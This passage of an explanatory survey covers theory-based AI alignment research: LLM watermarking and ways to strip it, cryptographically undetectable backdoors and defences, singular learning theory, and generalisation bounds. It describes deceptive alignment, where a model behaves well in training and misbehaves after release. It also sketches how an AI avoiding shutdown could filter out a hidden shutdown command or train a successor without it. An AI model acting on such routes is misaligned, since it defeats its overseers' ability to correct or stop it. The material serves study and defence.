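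If the text is long enough, this works even after random substitution of any fixed share of tokens below half, or random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. That problem is to find a hidden set of positions in strings of bits, given many strings labelled by whether the bits in those positions add up to an odd or even number, with some of the labels wrong. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) calls the original assumptions "relatively strong" and notes that later work weakened them for codes with a secret key.

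According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), any robust, undetectable watermark implies that a pseudorandom code exists. Researchers now use these codes to watermark images as well, as in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026).

If Aaronson's key stays secret, outsiders have to trust the company about what its detector found. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but would also let people edit a text until the mark disappeared, or put the mark on something the model never wrote. Aaronson told Filan that he didn't know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only the company could insert. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) gives such a scheme using digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the private key can produce. The scheme assumes that every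 block of text of a certain length contains enough entropy.

Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under fairly mild assumptions, no watermarking scheme can withstand every kind of rewriting. They assume that an attacker can tell whether a response is still good, and can make small random changes that often keep it good. After enough changes, the attacker has a good response almost unrelated to the original. A detector that seldom flags unwatermarked text must find no watermark in most good responses, so it will probably find none in this one.

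This is consistent with the result about pseudorandom codes, which covers a limited share of random errors, not an attacker who can keep rewriting the text. It does rule out a watermark that can't be removed without making the text worse. Aaronson's scheme is vulnerable to simpler attacks, because translating the text or paraphrasing it with another model replaces the tokens that carry the signal.

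### Deployment

OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly, Aaronson says, because it feared that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind uses what he calls an extremely similar scheme in Gemini, as part of SynthID, its system for marking AI output. In late 2025, people still had to apply to use the detector, and Google granted access sparingly, so it did little to help the many professors who had asked Aaronson for a way to catch cheating.

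The obstacle at OpenAI was commercial, so a law might help, since a company loses less by marking its text if its competitors have to do the same. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way where technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a method. Rules are harder to enforce for models whose weights anyone can download. Aaronson's watermark is part of the program around the model, and people who run the model themselves can leave it out. He considers it an open problem to build a watermark into the weights that can't be removed without retraining the model.

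Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment think watermarking is beside the point, because they want to prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone and care much less about AI-written term papers. He replies that it raises the general question of whether, and in what sense, people can mark an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own. He would like a watermark at the level of ideas that survives translation and paraphrase, but nobody has satisfactorily defined one.

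His reply makes a good case for the research question, but a weaker one for the existing scheme as an alignment method. Aaronson described the method as putting GPT inside a "cryptographic box" and proving things about the box. Because the theorem is about the box, it needs no definition of good behaviour, which is why it was possible to prove, but it also gives no information about the model's aims. The scheme is mainly useful against people who misuse a model. A system that had taken control of the computers it runs on could stop using the box.

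### Undetectable backdoors

The work on backdoors concerns the model itself. Shafi Goldwasser began it with Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. She had helped to establish the mathematical foundations of cryptography in the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application very slightly, and it sells this service to applicants.

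They define a backdoor as a training procedure that produces a model and a key, together with a second procedure that uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish such models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while in the white-box version the tester also sees the weights and the training data.

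They proved one theorem for each version:

- **Black-box:** If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone to make new ones.
- **White-box:** For two specific training methods, a trainer who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that remains undetectable to someone with full access. For one method, this assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the other, it assumes the hardness of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in an otherwise random network.

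If these assumptions hold, nobody can certify in general that a finished model is safe against small malicious changes to its inputs. A corrupted version of a perfectly robust training method could produce models that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, but that can be fooled on every input.

The white-box theorem is weaker than it first seemed. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Aaronson said in 2025 that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical problems with the paper. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa explain one of them in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The 2022 paper does not address whether people without the key could produce equally good adversarial inputs. For the lattice-based backdoor, people without the key can efficiently produce better ones, so the key gives its holder no advantage. The alteration to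 the model may still be undetectable, but it matters much less.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a different backdoor that does give the keyholder a provable advantage, and it works in deep networks. The key lets its holder change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible under standard assumptions. If the first layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, the advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Models with and without the backdoor differ statistically by about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, so when the compression is strong, even a tester with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling them apart.

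This result requires a first layer of fixed random weights and later layers that do not magnify or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. Another group's white-box result covers a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that even its honest models must contain scrambled programs and that the method is far from practical.

An attacker who can only tamper with training data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who teaches a model a secret trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If 10,000 examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient learner can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it.

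Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, while both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. It still suggests that the threat of a cryptographic backdoor comes mainly from whoever controls the weights or the training process.

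### Defence without detection

A user may be able to defend against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results so that u cancels out.

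Each of the three requests looks random, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time, even if the program always fails on x and y themselves. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. They assume nothing about the model, but the task must have this kind of structure, and nobody knows of anything similar for open-ended questions to a language model.

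ARC took a different approach in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's game, the attacker first picks a class of inputs and an original function. One input is then selected at random as the trigger, and the attacker picks a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the two functions would be interchangeable and the defender could only guess.

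A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the set of possible functions. To do this, the defender learns a new function from a limited number of the suspect function's answers, repeats this several times with new samples, and takes a majority vote among the learned functions. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the given input, the defender flags that input.

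For example, if d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender uses about 200,000 answers in each round. The chance that a round includes any altered answer is at most about 20%. If it includes none, the learned function mispredicts the original's answer on the given input about 0.5% of the time. With enough rounds, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

The strategy takes exponential time in general, though an efficient version exists for any set of functions that an efficient PAC learner can learn. But for polynomial-size logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, if one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling exist.

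Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks an input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. About one random input in a million reaches a given leaf 20 checks deep, so an alteration that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in the original tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore flag any input that does, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This is a small example of the kind of method ARC hopes to find for neural networks.

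### From planted backdoors to deceptive models

ARC's interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, points out that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give no worst-case guarantees. A deceptive model would resemble a backdoored one whose trigger is any clue that training is over.

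In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains where the analogy fails. The defender's best strategy relies on avoiding a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger is not random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is in training. The strategy also involves training new models, which might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. ARC concludes that this defence probably exploits a flaw in the analogy.

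The negative results also apply imperfectly to ordinary training, which is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic backdoor. ARC still takes them seriously because trained networks are hard to interpret in a looser sense. A defender who knew the attacker's key could easily find the planted backdoor, which is one reason ARC plans to watch training as well as study the finished weights. The theorems provide no evidence about how often deception arises.

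Aaronson has suggested using backdoors for safety. Developers could train a hidden shutdown command into a powerful AI and rely on cryptography to keep the AI, or anyone who stole it, from finding the command in the weights. They would have to keep the command secret from every AI system that might look for it.

But an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. An AI trying to avoid shutdown could filter out its own shutdown output without knowing which command triggers it. It could also train a successor that lacks the command, although it would then have to align that successor. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) note in *Backdoors in ML Models* that a simple change to every input disables even the 2022 black-box backdoor, whether or not the user knows it is there.

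The filter would be less useful if the hidden command triggered something the AI also does in its normal work, because blocking that behaviour would damage its performance. Aaronson has posed the general open problem of defining, and then building, a backdoor that a model can remove only by losing useful abilities.

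## What did statistical physics and singular learning theory bring?

Unlike a cryptographic backdoor, which someone has to build deliberately, the weights of an ordinary network come from a training run that nobody controls in detail. Winer's work with cumulants at ARC uses physicists' tools for calculation. Physics also offers a way to describe training itself, through a few bulk quantities and the phase transitions in them. UK AISI names the loss (the error that training reduces) and the local learning coefficient as candidates for these quantities. The second comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Murfet and his colleagues at Timaeus have done much of the work of applying this theory to alignment.

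### Order parameters

A piece of iron contains many atoms that act like tiny magnets, but one number, their average alignment q, describes the whole piece well. Physicists call such a number an order parameter. In Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, the system settles at the lowest point of a curve such as (r/2)q² + (u/4)q⁴, where u is positive and r depends on the temperature. When r is positive, the lowest point is at q = 0 and the iron is not magnetic. When r is negative, there are two lowest points, one on each side of zero, and the iron becomes magnetic in one direction or the other.

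At the transition r is zero, so the curve has no quadratic term and is very flat at the bottom. Weak outside influences then have large effects. If u and r are both 1, a magnetic field of strength 0.001 moves q by about 0.001. If r is 0 instead, the same field moves q by 0.1, the cube root of 0.001. The system also settles more slowly, because only a weak force pulls it back.

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) looks for both effects in small neural networks, with q calculated from the weights. Near the transition, the network's reliance on a chosen input feature grows only as q². The response measured through the network's predictions can therefore stay finite while the response of q grows without limit. This suggests that someone who monitors only a model's behaviour could miss a warning sign visible in its weights.

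### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameter settings give different predictions and the loss rises in every direction around the best setting. Neural networks break both assumptions. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and outputs a·tanh(bx), where x is the input, and the correct output is always 0. The network is right whenever a or b is 0, so its best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Larger networks have many more redundancies of this kind.

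The learning coefficient λ measures how much room such redundancies leave around a solution. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Watanabe showed that as ε gets smaller, their volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. With one parameter w, the calculation is short:

- **Loss w²:** The loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The length of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
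- **Loss w⁴:** The loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). The length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

When ε is one in 10,000, the intervals are 0.02 and 0.2 long. When ε is one in 100 million, they are 0.0002 and 0.02 long, so the second is now a hundred times as long as the first.

A regular model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, or one half for each parameter. In a singular model λ is smaller, because flat directions contribute less and completely free ones contribute nothing. Parameters can also interact. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) give the example of two parameters with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is only 1/4, compared with 1 for w₁² + w₂². They also interpret λ in terms of information, since halving a small error takes about λ more bits to specify the parameters. Unlike the VC dimension, which describes everything a network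 could learn, λ describes one particular solution.

### When the simpler solution wins

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to all possible settings of the weights instead of choosing one. After n examples, the probability of a setting with average loss L is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−nL). The total probability of a region depends on how low its loss goes and on how many settings come close to that minimum.

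Most of the region's share comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the total is roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the minimum loss. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy, nL + λ log n. The learner's belief concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity, but the first grows faster as examples accumulate.

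Suppose one solution has a λ of 10 and another has a λ of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. After 100,000 examples, the second solution's advantage in accuracy is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, while the penalty for its extra complexity is 40 × log(100,000), or about 460, so the simpler solution wins. The advantage and penalty are equal when 0.001n = 40 log n, which happens at about 527,000 examples. After a million, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is about 553, so the complex solution wins.

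The change is abrupt. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the odds favour the simpler solution by about 10,000 to one at 517,000 examples, and favour the more complex one by about as much at 537,000. This is a phase transition, with the number of examples in place of temperature. It matters for alignment because the simpler solution might be the wrong one. If telling raters what they want to hear were simpler than being honest, and only slightly less accurate on the training data, a Bayesian learner could prefer it until it had seen a great many examples.

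### Measuring λ in a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Lau and colleagues estimate a local version, which describes the surroundings of the weights that training actually found:

1. Record the loss at the trained weights.
2. Move the weights slightly downhill on a random batch of data, add random noise, and pull them gently back towards where they started. Repeat this many times.
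3. Average the loss along this random walk and subtract the original loss. Multiply the difference by nβ, where a larger β makes the walk favour low loss more strongly.

An ideal random walk has an average extra loss of 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same values as the volume calculation. The walk in step 2 is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It uses only a small batch of data at a time, which makes it feasible for large networks.

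Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have layers but no activation functions. These are among the few networks whose true λ is known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In an image classifier, where the true λ is unknown, training with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have shown the difference.

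### Stages in small transformers

Timaeus's best-known experiment applied the method throughout training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters, and the other, with about 50,000, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers divided each training run into stages at the points where the estimated λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

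| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | Learned common short phrases and began to use word position |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | Began to form parts that look back at the previous token, while estimated λ fell |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
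| Language model | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression model | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression model | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression model | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs, while estimated λ fell |
| Regression model | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

Training runs from different random starting points went through similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between stages, so λ seems to have added information. However, Hoogland and colleagues chose which changes to look for, and with enough measurements it may not be hard to find a change to match each stage. They describe their results as two case studies and leave to future work the question of whether changes in λ cause the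 changes in structure.

### Larger models

Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and researchers from Timaeus founded, says that Timaeus connects pure theory to applications "at billion-parameter scale". The evidence for this varies in strength.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then compressed each model by rounding its weights to a limited set of values. In theory, a model with a higher λ should need more values, because fewer nearby settings of its weights work equally well. Over much of training, the number of values needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5 increased almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

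This is a weaker check than the figure suggests. In most of the models, both λ and the number of values needed rose steadily during training, and any two quantities that both rise will be correlated. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of values against the training step instead of λ. They also left some checkpoints (saved copies of the model) out of the linear fits.

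Another line of work uses susceptibilities, named after the measure of how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. A network's susceptibility measures how much one of its properties would change if training put slightly more weight on a particular example. Researchers can estimate this without retraining the network. If the losses on a training example and on a test tend to rise and fall together during the random walk, giving that example more weight should lower the loss on the test.

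*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) sorts pieces of text by their susceptibilities in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, producing 510 interpretable groups. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's activity into components. The groups were still coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Researchers can also run the calculation in reverse, by choosing a change they want and working out which training examples to emphasise. *Patterning* (2026) uses this method to influence how small transformers form the circuit that contains induction heads. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies it to a practical problem in a 9-billion-parameter model.

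Wang and colleagues used a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can be trained to produce better ones. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The benchmark they used has easy comparisons, where the better answer is also the longer or more formatted one, and hard comparisons, where the better answer is the plainer one. They specified that the loss should rise on the easy comparisons and fall on the hard ones. They then calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model from the start.

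Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the model relied less on style but did not judge answers better overall. The best comparable result from another method, which needed no retraining, was a gain of 13.2 points on the hard comparisons in a different model. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips.

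The reweighting also lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy comparisons in the part of the benchmark that checks whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal, because the method had sharply reduced the weight of many of them. When they reset those weights to normal and retrained, accuracy fell by only 13 points and the gain on the hard comparisons remained.

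The weights also improved other models in the same family, by 16.0 points on the hard comparisons at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. A Llama model with a different design gained only 2.8 points. This is the best evidence so far that the programme can do something useful with a large model. But the theory covers only small changes to the data, and these were large. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues say the method's success with such large changes is an empirical finding that the theory does not predict.

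### Belief states

Simplex, another alignment research organisation, uses computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics. The theory describes what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. When a hidden process produces the data, the system must remember a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far.

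Suppose someone tosses one of two coins, and an observer sees only the results. Coin A gives heads 90% of the time and coin B gives heads half the time. After each toss there is a 10% chance that the person switches coins. If the observer starts with no idea which coin is in use, then after one head they should think there is a 61% chance that the next toss will use coin A, and after two heads a 69% chance. This probability contains all the information from past tosses that helps to predict future ones.

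When a process has three hidden states, each belief about them is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach sometimes form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of such a process, only to predict the next token and without access to the hidden states. They found that a linear map from the transformer's internal activity reproduced the fractal.

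The result gives interpretability researchers a precise prediction of what to look for, which they seldom have. But Shai and colleagues could calculate the right beliefs because they had designed the process themselves. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human writing, so making a similar prediction for a large language model is much harder.

### Bayesian learning and ordinary training

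An obvious objection to singular learning theory is that its theorems describe a Bayesian learner, while ordinary training follows a single path through the space of weights. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that Bayesian learning is the best-understood method for singular models, and contrasts it with the gradient-based training that developers use. In the theory, transitions happen as the number of examples grows, but Timaeus looks for them as the number of training steps grows.

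Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the link is an analogy. They point to earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs), in which Bayesian learning and ordinary training both moved abruptly between the same kinds of solution. But they also found stages in which the estimated λ fell, and the standard picture of a learner giving up simplicity for accuracy explains only increases. The theory allows λ to fall at constant loss, since that would reduce the free energy, but nobody has fully explained these stages.

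The physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli aim instead to change the training method so that it follows a known distribution. Their project is one of 60 that the Alignment Project selected from more than 800 applications. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes their method, Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Ordinary training resembles a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops, and it is hard to predict which valley it will stop in. Energy Conserving Descent resembles a ball rolling without friction, which never loses energy. If the ball's motion is chaotic enough, physicists can calculate how much of its time it spends in each region.

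The project will test the method at a meaningful scale, including whether changing the transformer's attention blocks speeds up training. Silverstein and Ganguli will also study whether they can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions" and away from simpler, misaligned ones. The free energy example raised this worry, because in it the simpler solution is more likely until there is enough data. Knowing the distribution could let developers calculate the odds of an aligned solution and try to change them, but it would not by itself make that solution more likely.

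### What the sampler measures

Another objection is that λ is defined by what happens extremely close to a solution, but the sampler's random walk has to move some distance to measure anything. Urdshals and colleagues list several problems with current practice. The theorems behind the sampler require conditions that do not hold for all neural networks. In theory the choice of β should not matter much, but in practice it changes the estimates, and the one value with a theoretical justification gives unstable results.

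Their estimates for the Pythia models are also in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic. If each constrained direction adds one half to λ, an estimate of 500 corresponds to 1,000 constrained directions. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, only about one direction in seven million would then be constrained.

The usual reply is that comparisons can be useful even if the absolute values are wrong. Timaeus mostly follows one model through training with fixed sampler settings, hoping that any bias stays about the same. Researchers also try a range of settings first. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports testing step sizes and values of β on a few training runs before choosing one combination for the main experiment. But the bias may not stay the same. In tests on deep linear networks, *From Global to Local* (2025) found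 that all the samplers it compared behaved differently depending on how degenerate the solution was, and degeneracy is what λ is supposed to measure.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out the most demanding outside test. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they studied how a Pythia model with a billion parameters matches brackets. They identified 26 parts of the network responsible for this by removing or altering parts and observing the effect. They then measured the geometry of all 144 parts at 154 points in training and compared the results of the two methods.

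Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues held the weights close enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except that restraint. So they used their own method, which stayed in a region where the predictions barely changed. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic. In one comparison, ordinary curvature, which statisticians have measured for decades, accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the next correction made up only about 0.03%.

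The geometry partly agreed with what the parts do. Changes in curvature during training had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much the predictions depended on a part, though much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. At the end of training, ranking the parts by a sampler-based estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with ranking them by the effect of removing them. On natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the responsible parts, the correlation fell to 0.16.

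One result favours the standard sampler, whose estimate tracked how the model learned to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket. None of the close-range measurements tracked this. The sampler may therefore detect something real about learning, even if what it measures is not the theory's λ.

### Good and bad transitions

Even a perfect measurement of λ would not show whether a change was harmful. In the later stages of the regression experiment, the model improved on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. The falling λ showed that the model was changing, but Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests to find out how. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether measures such as λ can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty.

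Susceptibilities help with this because they connect a change in the data to a behaviour that someone has chosen to measure, but that person still has to choose well. After the problem with refusals, Wang and colleagues tried a more detailed target with separate goals for 15 parts of the benchmark. Accuracy on the easy comparisons that test for unnecessary refusals then fell by 1.7 points instead of 44, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. Resolution acknowledges that singular learning theory might identify the "knobs" that control a model's behaviour without showing how to set them, and suggests that scalable oversight might supply the settings.

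## Can learning theory predict behaviour on new kinds of input?

Estimates of λ can show that a network is changing during training, but a developer also needs to know what the finished network will do with inputs unlike any it has seen. Theorists have proved guarantees about unseen inputs since the 1980s, but those guarantees assume that the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Much recent work tries to weaken that assumption.

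### The simplest bound

Suppose a learner has a finite set H of rules to choose from and picks one that fits all m of its training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate on new examples is at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |H| is the number of rules. The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
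2. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

With a million rules and δ at 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%. A rule with a higher error rate has less than a one in 100 million chance of fitting all of those examples, so even with a million such rules, the chance that any of them fits is less than 1%.

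The same formula is of little use for a large language model. A network with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so |H| is 2 to the power of 112 billion and ln|H| is about 78 billion. Guaranteeing a 1% error rate would take about 8 trillion examples. Developers do train on trillions of tokens, but the proof assumes independent examples, and tokens in the same document are far from independent. For a model fine-tuned on 100,000 human judgements, the formula gives an error rate of at most 776,000, which theorists call a vacuous bound because no error rate can exceed 1.

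Replacing the number of rules with the VC dimension doesn't solve this. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the VC dimension of a modern network is also typically far too large for the standard theorems to explain how well it performs. The bound treats every setting of the weights alike, although training strongly favours some over others. The learning coefficient is one attempt to measure the complexity of the solution that training found. Another is to compress the trained model and count the bits that remain, which can bring the bound below 1.

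### When the source changes

Even with a better count of rules, a guarantee of low error on the training distribution would not ensure low error after release. Suppose a model misbehaves on one training input in a billion. That error rate is ten million times lower than the 1% that 8 trillion examples would guarantee. But if the triggering input is a sign that the model has been released, it may be present in every conversation after release, and the model will then fail every time.

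Aaronson and colleagues measure the size of such a change with the weight ratio, ρ. For every event with a probability of at least ε in use, they divide its probability in training by its probability in use, and ρ is the smallest result. A rule that fails on a share ε of inputs in use must fail on at least a share ρε in training, so the old proof works with ρε in place of ε, and the learner needs roughly 1/ρ times as many examples. In the case above, ρ is at most one in a billion, so 8 trillion examples become 8 billion trillion. If the trigger never occurs in training, ρ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

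Their example of a missing trigger is a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It might learn to detect cats, or it might learn to detect cats when that pixel is red and dogs otherwise. Both rules fit the training data, but they disagree on every photo in which the pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the classical theory can't explain why it won't.

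The field of domain adaptation has studied such changes since 2006, when Shai Ben-David and others proved the first general bounds. A standard version is

error in use ≤ error in training + D + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error, in training plus in use, that any single rule in H can achieve. It no longer stands for the learning coefficient. D is the largest gap, across all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use.

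To see why the bound holds, let h be the learned rule and h* the rule that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most D more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding h*'s error in use, D, and the training errors of both rules gives the bound.

A developer can measure the error in training, at least where the labels are reliable. Estimating D requires a sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, though not their correct labels, and nobody has a representative sample before release. Even then, D would probably be useless for a large network. In the example of the red pixel, the two rules always agree in training and always disagree on photos with a yellow pixel, so D is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Measuring λ is harder still, because it requires the right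 answers on the new inputs, which are unavailable when a system does work people can't check.

### Is alignment a problem of new inputs?

Aaronson argues for treating alignment as a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, based on the example of a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. He asks how, without theorems about prompts unlike those in training, anyone could begin to distinguish that model from one with good aims.

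A useful test of how much this covers is UK AISI's list of ways learning can fail: a shift in the inputs, an adversary who supplies a worst-case prompt, a misspecified reward, a failure of human oversight, and the emergence of a hidden optimiser (a process inside the model that pursues its own goal).

Aaronson's description fits a shift in the inputs by definition. It also fits a hidden optimiser that behaves well until it is released, and an adversary's prompt, though only a worst-case guarantee would cover the prompt.

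A misspecified reward can make a model behave badly even when it generalises perfectly from its training. If raters prefer flattering answers, training will produce a model that flatters them, the testers and the public. The same can happen when oversight fails. If raters can't spot a certain kind of bug, a model can learn to write code containing it, and testers with the same blind spot will pass the code.

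Someone could extend Aaronson's argument by treating the questions that people can judge as the training distribution and harder questions as the new distribution. Alignment would then depend on whether good behaviour carries over from the easy questions to the hard ones. This covers many failures of oversight, but not cases where the reward is wrong on easy questions too. His claim describes deception and failures in unfamiliar situations well, but it is too broad as a description of alignment as a whole.

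### Hallucination

One of the most successful recent uses of learning theory explains why language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence. This failure, called hallucination, occurs even on familiar kinds of input. Adam Kalai, who wrote his doctoral thesis on probabilistic and online methods in machine learning, now works at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, a problem that learning theorists have studied for decades.

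The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Suppose there are V true statements and E plausible false ones. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Its test is an equal mix of true statements from the training data and false ones picked at random. The theorem says that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − calibration gap

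The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data.

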